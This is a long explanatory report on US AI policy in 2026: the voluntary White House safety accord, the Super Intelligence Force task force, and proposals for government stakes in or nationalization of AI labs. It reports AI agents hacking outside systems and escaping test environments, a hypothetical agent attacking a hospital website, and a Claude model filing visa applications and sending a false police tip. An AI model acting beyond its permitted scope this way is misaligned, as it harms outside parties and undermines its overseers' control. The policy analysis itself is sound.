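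In September Amodei went further and called on the leading companies to slow down. Elon Musk and Sam Altman also wanted to give safety measures time to catch up. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the danger of runaway AI and stressed that each company was responsible for the safety of its own products, according to Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says AI leaders 'have to self-police' AI technology*. Zuckerberg therefore differed from Meta's chief scientist, at least in emphasis.

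Huang had a commercial reason to resist a slowdown, since Nvidia sells the chips that labs use to train larger models. But the companies that wanted a slowdown were still competing. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that its leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

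The White House also had to consider voters ahead of the midterm elections on 3 November. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55 percent thought it would be good to slow AI development (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

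### The lunch on 29 September

On the morning of 29 September, Trump launched America.gov, an AI chatbot that helps people use government services. The Associated Press reported that he promised at the launch to "never stifle the growth of a technology" he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution.

He then had lunch in the East Room of the White House with the leaders of the largest AI companies. Huang sat on his right and Musk on his left. Amodei, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman were also there. Vice President JD Vance, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and House Speaker Mike Johnson attended as well. Altman was presenting new products at OpenAI's developer conference that day.

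After lunch Trump took questions on the White House driveway for about half an hour, with the executives standing behind him. He announced that they had signed an accord, which reporters had not seen. When Axios asked for comment, the White House replied, "Turn on TRUTH notifications", meaning alerts from Trump's social media account (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Trump posted the text late that evening, when the executives were no longer there to explain it.

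He also said the companies had agreed to win over communities that opposed new data centers, by giving more money to local schools or reducing energy costs. That promise is not among the steps in the document they signed.

The idea for the accord seems to have come from Zuckerberg. According to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026), he began thinking about a pact the previous week, when he sat next to Johnson at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. He discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that five people familiar with the meeting confirmed the account to Politico. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

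The White House asked companies for promises in 2023, but this time an executive who wanted no slowdown offered them, and the accord reflects his position. The signers declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", which is close to what Huang and Zuckerberg had argued all month. They neither agreed to slow down nor set any condition under which they would.

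Amodei signed anyway. He told reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". He may have thought outside audits were worth having even without a slowdown. Refusing would also have been awkward while his company was still fighting the Pentagon in court.

### The four layers

Press reports give the accord two titles, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and on the day of the accord he ordered federal agencies to use it. Researchers normally reserve the term for systems far more capable than people, but the accord covers frontier models that companies already sell.

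The text takes up one page, followed by a page of signatures. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, sets out most of it. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models is to have "four layers of controls and audits":

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning how well they follow their developers' intentions. It does this during training and after release, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also has to ensure that its models do not hack or enter systems "in unintended ways".
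2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a lab is testing an agent on a simulated network, and a technician has left an internet connection open. The agent finds the connection and starts to attack a hospital's website. Under the first layer, monitoring software should notice the outside traffic and stop the test. Under the second, an internal team should have tested beforehand whether that software's alarms worked. The external auditor would probably come later, perhaps months later, and could find that the lab had never checked its test environments for open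 connections. The board committee could then order managers to start checking.

All of this could prevent a second incident and might prevent the first. But the four layers deal only with reporting inside the company, so the lab would not have to tell the hospital or the government what had happened.

The design resembles financial auditing at large companies. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have independent audit committees. Their outside auditors follow detailed standards, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors' work. AI has no comparable body of rules. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what the controls are intended to do, so a lab with modest controls could pass if they worked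 as planned.

The signers did agree to meet regularly and develop standards and best practices as models improve. If those standards become specific, auditors will have a firmer basis for judging a company. The standards could also favor the six companies that write them. No smaller lab signed, and Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that some were already unhappy that the White House had kept its August testing framework private.

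The fourth layer may matter most. While the executives were in Washington, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people at OpenAI noticed the danger, but the executives they told did not act. A board committee that hears directly from such people has a chance to overrule the executives, though how much of a chance depends on the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so he could replace the members of a committee that defied him.

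Near the end, the signers wrote that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". They added that they would carry out the steps whether or not the law required it, but set no date for doing so.

### Who signed, and how the accord differs from 2023

Pichai, Amodei, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Musk and Huang signed for Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Trump also signed, although none of the four steps requires the government to do anything. Nadella and Bezos attended the lunch, but Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Both companies had signed the 2023 commitments, and neither has opposed audits in principle, so it is hard to tell why they did not sign this time. Of the six companies that signed, only xAI had not made the 2023 commitments.

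| | 2023 commitments | September 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signers | Seven companies in July 2023, and nine more by July 2024 | Six companies and President Trump |
| Content | Eight promises, on matters such as testing, security and marking AI-generated content | Four layers of controls and audits, and regular meetings on standards |
| Means of checking | Public reports on major new models, but no audit of the promises | An internal team, an external auditor and a board committee |
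| Consequence of breach | None stated | None stated |

On paper, the accord makes compliance easier to check than the 2023 commitments did. Wang and colleagues could judge those commitments only by what companies chose to publish, whereas an auditor could inspect a company's systems.

In 2023 companies promised to publish the abilities, limits and test results of new models, whereas in 2026 they promised that auditors would report to a committee of the board. Outsiders can check whether a company has appointed an auditor and a committee, but they cannot learn what the auditor found unless the company discloses it.

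The Associated Press noted that the companies were already doing some of what they agreed to, or had already promised to do it. The accord may change little for those companies, but it could have more effect on a company that had no outside evaluator before.

### What "morally binding" adds

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding". Johnson described it more precisely as a "statement of principles" whose commitments were "voluntary on behalf of the industry".

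A court cannot order a company to meet a moral obligation, and Trump gained no power to fine or restrict a company that ignored this one. Vice President Harris had also appealed to the companies' moral responsibility in 2023, without a new law to enforce it.

Trump said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and added that the companies would be "policing each other". He also pointed out that the Justice Department and the FBI still enforced existing law.

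A safety failure can hurt a company's business, since a bank that reads about an escaped agent may choose another supplier. But customers know about the incidents of 2026 largely because the companies disclosed them, and a company that expects to lose customers has a reason to disclose less. It is also unclear how the companies would police each other. Rivals would be glad to publicize a competitor's failure, but the accord does not let one company inspect another.

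Breaking a promise might still have indirect legal effects. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. If a company told its customers that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had, the FTC might bring a similar case. Officials could also retaliate informally against a company that broke its word, which no lab could rule out after the restrictions on Anthropic's models in June.

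Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and called it "a form of protection". The main difference from a constitution is that nobody can enforce the accord. It may have protected the signers most, because they could now answer calls for legislation by pointing to a promise that the President had signed.

### Should the companies police themselves?

The accord pleased people who think regulation would come late and do harm. Trump's adviser David Sacks posted that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the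 freedom to innovate, and said that innovation includes finding ways to make models safer.

Cato Institute analyst Londoño (2026) gives the accord more qualified support in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Londoño considers it a positive step in many ways because it could lead to an industry standard for governing frontier AI, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

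There is a practical case for this approach. Companies can change their own standards in weeks as models improve, while Congress had not passed a general AI law more than three years after the 2023 commitments. The people who understand how an agent got out of a test environment mostly work for the companies that built the agent. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves without a law, as OpenAI did the day before the lunch when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

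Critics objected less to the four layers than to the lack of any way to enforce them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, Connor Martin finds the safeguards sensible but objects that a pledge worded with "believe" and "should" compels nobody. Martin argues that the pledge will not slow companies down until a safety failure hurts them more than racing ahead helps them. The objection to the wording is slightly unfair, since the signers also wrote that their companies "are committed to doing this". The argument about incentives is strong, because a lab that delays a model bears the whole loss itself, while the harm from an escaped agent falls partly on strangers.

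The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the government should put "so much faith in self-policing" when better models would make hacking incidents more serious. Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, wanted legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs.

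The two sides disagree mostly about what a company will do when safety becomes expensive. OpenAI's record supports both, since it delayed one model voluntarily but had reportedly ignored warnings about others. A company that has just embarrassed itself may be unusually careful, so the delay is weak evidence of how OpenAI would behave after a year without incidents. Self-policing also covers only the companies that volunteer, and Microsoft and Amazon had already stayed out.

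Outsiders had another reason to question how hard officials would press the companies. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, according to The Straits Times. The President had therefore benefited from a donation by one of the people he was trusting to police AI, though the gift does not show that Brockman got anything in return.

### The Super Intelligence Force

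On the driveway Trump had suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and that he would soon choose someone to lead. On 4 October he instead announced a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, with four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, is the chairman.
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is a vice chair.
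- Andrew Ferguson is the chairman of the FTC.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. He used to be a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Vance and Bessent also belong to the task force (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump assigned it to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests. He said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*).

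Those two aims can conflict. A task force that wants to keep the American lead will hesitate to delay an American model, even one it has concerns about. CAISI has a similar pair of duties.

Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. It cannot fine a company or demand documents. But some of its members can do such things in their other jobs. Ferguson's agency can investigate companies and take them to court. Michael helps decide which models the Pentagon buys, and in March he called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a memorandum.

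The task force's first case came on 9 October, when Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. One test model submitted visa applications. In July, a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

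The task force's leaders responded by warning all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The leaders did not define a delay or name a penalty. The companies had not promised to notify the government of anything in the accord they signed two weeks earlier, so the leaders were asking for more than the companies had agreed to. Unlike the others, Anthropic had agreed in June to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and to report malicious activity, and Commerce had kept the right to bring back its export controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments may not cover a false police tip, which is neither a jailbreak nor an attack by a user, but Anthropic's lawyers would have had to take the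 warning seriously.

Anthropic could reasonably feel that it was suffering for its openness, since it found the incidents and reported them. If officials punish companies that report late but never learn about companies that do not report at all, they encourage companies to stay silent. But the Philadelphia police also had a fair complaint. A website's owner needs to know quickly that a false report came from a machine, and two months is a long time in a murder investigation.

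Most of the task force's other known work up to early December 2026 consists of plans. It held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk, in three areas listed by Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*:

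- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- "model control and accountability"

The third area could cover agents that escape from tests and the question of who pays for the damage. According to a White House account that Bloomberg reported, the members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

Clayton and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross are to run a working group on the September accord. They could use it to settle what the accord left vague, such as how independent an auditor has to be, though companies would still be free to disagree.

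Michael is in charge of building a system for labs to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. This could be the task force's most useful contribution, because one lab's report might help another avoid the same mistake. For the system to work, Michael would have to decide which incidents count, how quickly companies must report them and who may read the reports. Labs will also want to know whether officials could use their reports against them. Anthropic has a particular reason to ask, because Michael argued that the company was a threat to the Pentagon's supply chain.

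### Trump's statements on AI risk

Trump's tone changed several times that fall, but his position on regulation changed much less. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Two weeks later he signed an accord in which companies promised to watch for biological and chemical threats and to stop their models from hacking. The remark and the accord are not strictly inconsistent, since he could believe that AI might help a terrorist but will not wipe out humanity.

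On 29 September he also rejected calls for "guardrails" and other restrictions. He described AI as a race with China in which there would be no "second place". The two governments had agreed a week earlier to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but he showed little interest in doing more. He asked "Why would I want to do anything?" when the United States was ahead.

By early November, Reuters reported, he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China. This change in his language came around the midterm elections, after months of incidents and with polls showing that voters were worried, and any of these may have influenced him. He did not say which guardrails he would accept. If he meant controls that companies choose for themselves, he had already accepted those in September.

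He gave a clearer answer on 19 November, when he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg. He no longer dismissed the risks outright, but he still wanted companies to manage them without binding rules.

Trump's condition about China had hardly changed since May, when he postponed his order on frontier models because he feared the US would lose its lead. The condition also makes the accord's line about future legislation less promising than it looked. The accord he signed left room for turning the four layers into law, but seven weeks later he ruled out robust regulation of any kind. Congress could still write the layers into law, though unless he changed his mind again, supporters might need enough votes to override a veto.

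## Proposals for public ownership or a government-led project

President Trump opposed strict regulation of AI companies in 2026, but he was willing to consider the government owning part of them. On 5 June he told reporters that the companies were so big that "pieces could be given to the American public". Other proposals go much further, ranging from government ownership of half of each company's stock to a single national AI project or an outright takeover.

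### Minority stakes

Sam Altman first suggested the idea to Trump, according to NOTUS's *Senate Republicans Break With Trump On His AI Equity Idea*. He offered to give the government OpenAI shares worth billions of dollars to calm public anger about AI. In July the Financial Times reported that the offer was for 5 percent. Altman wanted every leading American lab to put 5 percent of its shares into a common fund, The Decoder reports. His model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join, according to Tom's Hardware.

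The 5 percent figure became public days after the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), sees the plan as Trump demanding a cut in return for leaving the companies alone. The timing fits his view, but the talks had reportedly been going on for more than a year, so the dispute over GPT-5.6 cannot have started them.

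As of July the White House had published no details, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). The most likely model is an August 2025 deal in which the Commerce Department agreed to take 433.3 million shares in the chipmaker Intel, or 9.9 percent of the company. The government's payments totaled $8.87 billion, according to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025). Most of that was grant money already promised to Intel, and the rest came from a program to make secure chips. The average price of $20.47 a share was below the market price.

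The shares gave the government very little power. Intel described the holding as passive, with no board seat and no special right to information. Commerce must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on proposals that would break the agreement or damage the company's relationship with the government. However, one term puts pressure on Intel to keep at least 51 percent of its chip manufacturing business. If its stake falls below that level, the government can buy another 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, which would reduce the other owners' share of the company.

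A much smaller holding can give the government more control if the contract allows it. The government has a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, a special share that lets it veto certain decisions. The administration used it to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of a model or the transfer of its weights abroad, powers that an ordinary 5 percent stake would not provide.

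### The price and votes of a 10 percent stake

OpenAI's funding round in March 2026 valued the company at $852 billion. If the government bought 10 percent of the existing shares from investors at that valuation, it would pay $85.2 billion. A 10 percent stake in the form of newly issued shares would cost more, about $94.7 billion, because the government's cash would raise the company's value to $946.7 billion.

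Either purchase would cost roughly ten times as much as the Intel stake. OpenAI also has no large unpaid federal grants that officials could exchange for shares, so Congress would have to provide the money unless OpenAI donated the stake. Even a donation might need an act of Congress, according to The Decoder.

With one vote per share, the government would have 10 percent of the votes on matters such as a merger. It could not choose OpenAI's directors, because the company's nonprofit foundation appoints them under the structure OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

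A 10 percent stake in Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, would bring even fewer votes. The company's seven founders control 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If all the other shares voted equally, the government would have about 5 percent. A separate trust elects most of the board, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but a government with a tenth of the stock could not.

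The government can stop a release without owning shares, as Commerce showed when it restricted Anthropic's models in June. Owning shares could make officials less willing to act. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) points out that the government would have a financial interest in whether to limit an OpenAI model. If a three-month delay cut OpenAI's value by 5 percent, a 10 percent stake would lose about $4.3 billion. If the government owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it could also profit by restricting Anthropic. Altman's plan for equal stakes in every lab would remove most of the incentive to favor one lab over another, but the government could still lose money by delaying a release.

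Public accounting for such stakes is also poor. Federal budget rules count a share purchase as spending but provide little means of recording the returns, according to research cited in Fortune (2026). Privately held companies do not file securities reports that would disclose the government's holding.

Foreign customers might object too. Intel, which made 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that government ownership could bring new restrictions in other countries. An AI company with the US government as a shareholder would have the same problem in Europe, where some lawmakers already feared an American "kill switch".

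NOTUS found that at least a dozen Republican offices in Congress opposed Trump's idea. Senator Mike Rounds worried that the government would favor products in which it had a stake. Senator Josh Hawley, who wants more regulation of AI, said public ownership would combine "the worst of the big bureaucrats with the Big Tech monopolist". But Senator Bernie Moreno called the Intel deal "brilliant", saying President Biden would have given Intel the money without getting shares.

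### Half the stock

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on 18 June. It would impose a one-time tax of 50 percent of each AI company's stock and put the shares into a public fund. The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, AI data centers, AI computing equipment or advanced robotics, so it would apply to chipmakers as well as labs. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations.

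Companies would have to pay in newly issued shares. A company with 100 shares would create another 100 and give them to the fund. Existing shareholders would keep their shares, but a 10 percent stake would become 5 percent, and the government would pay nothing. The new shares would have to match each existing class, which seems designed to stop founders from keeping control through special voting shares.

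A seven-member commission would run the fund. The President would choose its members from lists supplied by the leaders of the Senate and the House, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and the President could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission would vote the fund's shares and place as many directors on each board as its votes allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of profit without being sued for it.

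With exactly half the votes, the commission could block any decision that needed a majority of shareholders, but could not pass one alone. It would therefore have much more influence than the government has at Intel, although managers would still run the company day to day.

In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Sanders estimates that a 5 percent annual payout could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic works, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But under the bill, no payout can require the fund to sell its shares, so most of the cash would probably have to come from dividends, and labs spending heavily on data centers may pay none for years. According to Fortune, when Sanders was asked what would happen if the companies made no profit, he said the public could not lose money because "We're not buying it. We're getting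 it."

The bill would also make it harder for companies to raise money. Whenever a company issued more stock, it would have to give the fund an equal number of free shares. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Under Sanders's bill, investors would have paid less for each of those shares, because the fund's matching free shares would have diluted their value.

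The Congressional Research Service notes that companies or shareholders might challenge the law as unconstitutional. They would probably argue that taking half a company is a seizure of property, which requires compensation, even if Congress calls it a tax.

### Control without ownership

In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke forecast that the government would gain control of the labs without buying them, though they did not recommend this. They use "soft nationalization" for a gradual process in which officials add controls as their security concerns grow. In their view, the government could combine these controls to meet nearly all its security needs and would take full ownership only as a last resort.

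They called a new Manhattan Project unrealistic, partly because investors had already put more than $1 trillion into the industry. Controlling a few important decisions would be cheaper and legally easier for the government than buying and running the companies.

The events of 2026 fit this forecast fairly well. The executive branch used testing agreements, a supply-chain risk designation and export controls without acquiring a share in any lab. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the United States is already on the path to soft nationalization. But the term may suggest more of a plan than officials had, because the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models while other agencies were trying to get access to them.

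A reader who commented on *Soft Nationalization* doubted that the government would stop short of ownership. The reader argued that if officials became convinced that superintelligence would transform civilization, they would find ways around the economic and legal obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something practically identical.

### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of a single government project in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AI to surpass humans within a few years and give the first country to have it a decisive military advantage. He argued that private labs could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He therefore predicted that the US government would start some form of AI project by 2027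 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner thought that the leading labs, the cloud computing companies and the government might form a joint venture, perhaps through defense contracts, and that the main researchers would move to a secure site. He did not expect soldiers to seize the labs. Companies could still sell civilian products based on the technology. He presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also thought private control of superintelligence would be worse.

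In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or outperform people at all intellectual work. It recommended long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its highest priority rating.

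Neither measure would merge the labs or transfer their ownership, so private companies could own models that taxpayers helped to fund. If the government wanted a right to use or control those models, Congress would have to put it in the law or the contracts.

### Full takeover

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) describes AI as a "weapon of mass destruction" in the hands of a few untrustworthy executives, and sees the dispute as one over sovereignty that the public has to win.

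Ackerman's argument relies partly on a bill drafted by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model likely to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ackerman reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms legal. Ackerman is more convincing on secrecy. Some AI researchers say their technology might kill everyone, and outsiders cannot tell whether this is an honest warning or a way to make the companies look powerful before they sell shares. But compulsory inspections could deal with the secrecy without a takeover.

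Ackerman proposes doing this through the Defense Production Act. But the Act's requisition power has expired, so Congress would almost certainly have to pass a new law. The Constitution would still require "just compensation", which courts normally base on market value. At the March valuation, compensation for OpenAI alone would be about $852 billion. After readers interpreted an earlier version of the argument as a call for a bailout, Ackerman learned that France had paid heavily for the industries it nationalized in the 1980s.

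Two economists, Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett, made a less sweeping case in May 2026 for nationalizing parts of the industry. As Khanna (2026) summarizes it in *Who should own AI?*, they argue that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology, that a few firms could turn their wealth into political power, and that the public paid for much of the early research. Khanna replies that software is much harder to contain than a reactor, and that government labs would probably be slower and less capable. Khanna concedes that the case for public ownership is strongest for frontier models, and much weaker for chip factories and start-ups.

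The proposals also differ in who would run the companies and what Congress would have to do.

| Proposal | Who appoints the managers? | Who holds the weights? | What must Congress pass? | What do owners get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority stake | The company's board | The company | Funding for a purchase, and perhaps a law to accept donated shares | The agreed price, or nothing for donated shares |
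| Sanders's fund | The board, with directors chosen by the public commission | The company | Sanders's bill | Nothing |
| Soft nationalization | The company's board | The company, perhaps under government security rules | Nothing for existing powers; a statute for general licensing | Usually nothing |
| Aschenbrenner's project | Unsettled, but the government would have a large role | The joint project, at a secure site | Very large funding, and a statute if labs refused to join | Contract payments or a share in the venture |
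| US-China Commission's program | Not specified | Not specified | The program, its funding and long-term contracting powers | Contract payments |
| Ackerman's takeover | The government | The government | Almost certainly a takeover statute | Nothing, in Ackerman's view; market value, under the Constitution |

### Innovation and political favors

Thierer published a broad case against public ownership on 8 June 2026. He argues that nobody knows in advance which AI methods or companies will succeed, so many firms have to try different ideas and let customers choose. Under public ownership, officials would decide which companies and technical approaches to support. A few years ago, the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI firms. Anthropic did not exist in 2020, so a government that nationalized the industry that year could not have included it.

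He also warns that officials who oversee an industry tend to protect the companies already in it. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put in charge of the board that regulated airline fares and routes. Kahn concluded that the board served the airlines' interests so closely that the government should abolish it. A public owner of OpenAI might likewise hesitate to help a start-up that threatened OpenAI's profits.

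Thierer worries most about free speech, because AI models answer questions about politics. Officials who could stop U.S. Steel from closing a plant might use the same kind of power to change what a model tells people about the President. Ma (2026) reported that David Sacks opposed government stakes for a similar reason. Instead of government stakes, Thierer would use general regulation and broad taxes to address AI's dangers and unequal profits.

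Supporters can answer some of these objections. Sanders's bill bars the commission from coordinating competing companies or using the fund to rescue failing ones, and requires the commission to publish its votes. Baig and Annett would reply that a few firms already dominate frontier AI, so public ownership would not replace an open market. Thierer also treats small stakes and full ownership as versions of the same mistake, although an Intel-style stake gives officials no say over a company's products.

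His warning about favoritism applies even to small government stakes, because any shareholder benefits when the company grows. The speech objection is strongest against a single national project or a takeover, which could leave the public with no independent frontier model to compare with the government's.

### One Western project or several

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought, a research organization, examined how merging the Western labs into a single project would be likely to affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They tentatively concluded that a merger would be a bad idea.

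A single project would end the race among American companies, which might give researchers more time to work on safety. But China might respond by speeding up its own work, so the overall effect on racing is unclear. The effect on security is also unclear. The government could guard one site more heavily than several, but a project that held all the best technology would be a more valuable target for spies. Officials could also help several labs improve their security without merging them.

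They were more worried about power. Competing labs have to sell their models to attract customers, and none can easily keep the best abilities to itself. The leaders of a single project would have no competitors. If AI could do the work of soldiers, officials and researchers, those leaders would also need fewer people to cooperate, so fewer people could stop them by refusing.

Aschenbrenner answers that the American government already has checks that a private lab lacks, including elections, courts and a military chain of command. This is a good reason to prefer an elected President to an unchecked chief executive, but a weaker reason to have only one project, because Congress and the courts can supervise several labs and could use one lab's experts to test another's claims.

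### Provoking a rival

Katzke, who co-wrote *Soft Nationalization*, also wrote *The Manhattan Trap* with Gideon Futerman around the end of 2024. They argue that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. If the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, its rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival. China might then sabotage American data centers or start a war before the project succeeded.

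Racing would also leave less time to make the system controllable, so the winner might lose control of it. If the project did succeed, the few people in charge could have enough power to threaten the American democracy it was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They therefore think the United States should pursue an agreement that both sides can verify.

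Aschenbrenner would reply that China will race anyway, or steal the results. He argues that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety, and later offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they accept limits. But a rival that expected to fall hopelessly behind would have a reason to act before that offer came.

Much depends on whether each government could check what the other was doing. Large data centers are hard to hide, but inspectors would find it much harder to tell what a data center was running than to locate it. The Cairo Review suggests that the two governments start with talks on release thresholds, model testing and crisis communication, before security officials on both sides decide that state control is the only safe choice. The incident channel the governments agreed on in September 2026 covers only a small part of that agenda.

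## Should elected officials, companies or Congress decide?

In 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over who could limit the use of Anthropic's product. Like most of the disputes that year, this one had little to do with who owned the labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI responded that elected officials should have more power than companies. Dario Amodei of Anthropic defended a developer's right to refuse some uses. Some commentators thought Congress should settle the matter by law.

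### The argument from elections

Altman answered questions on X on 28 February 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement. He said he did not think "unelected leaders of private companies" should have as much power as an elected government, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. The following week he told an investment conference that it was "bad for society" if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked who was in charge, Gizmodo reported.

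Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, said that anyone who wants defense companies to go beyond what the law requires in choosing whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy" (Angelo, 2026, *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*). He thinks executives would then end up controlling American foreign policy. Anduril sells to the Pentagon, which gives Luckey an interest in the answer but doesn't refute his argument.

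Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. In a democracy, people whom voters can remove should decide questions of war, surveillance and foreign policy.
2. Voters can remove a President but not a chief executive.
3. A supplier that forbids some lawful uses of its product takes part in those decisions.
4. Officials may therefore require suppliers to allow any lawful use.

Voters have limited control over executive branch officials, but they have none over Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is an appointee, and President Trump cannot be elected again, so voters can punish Trump only through his party.

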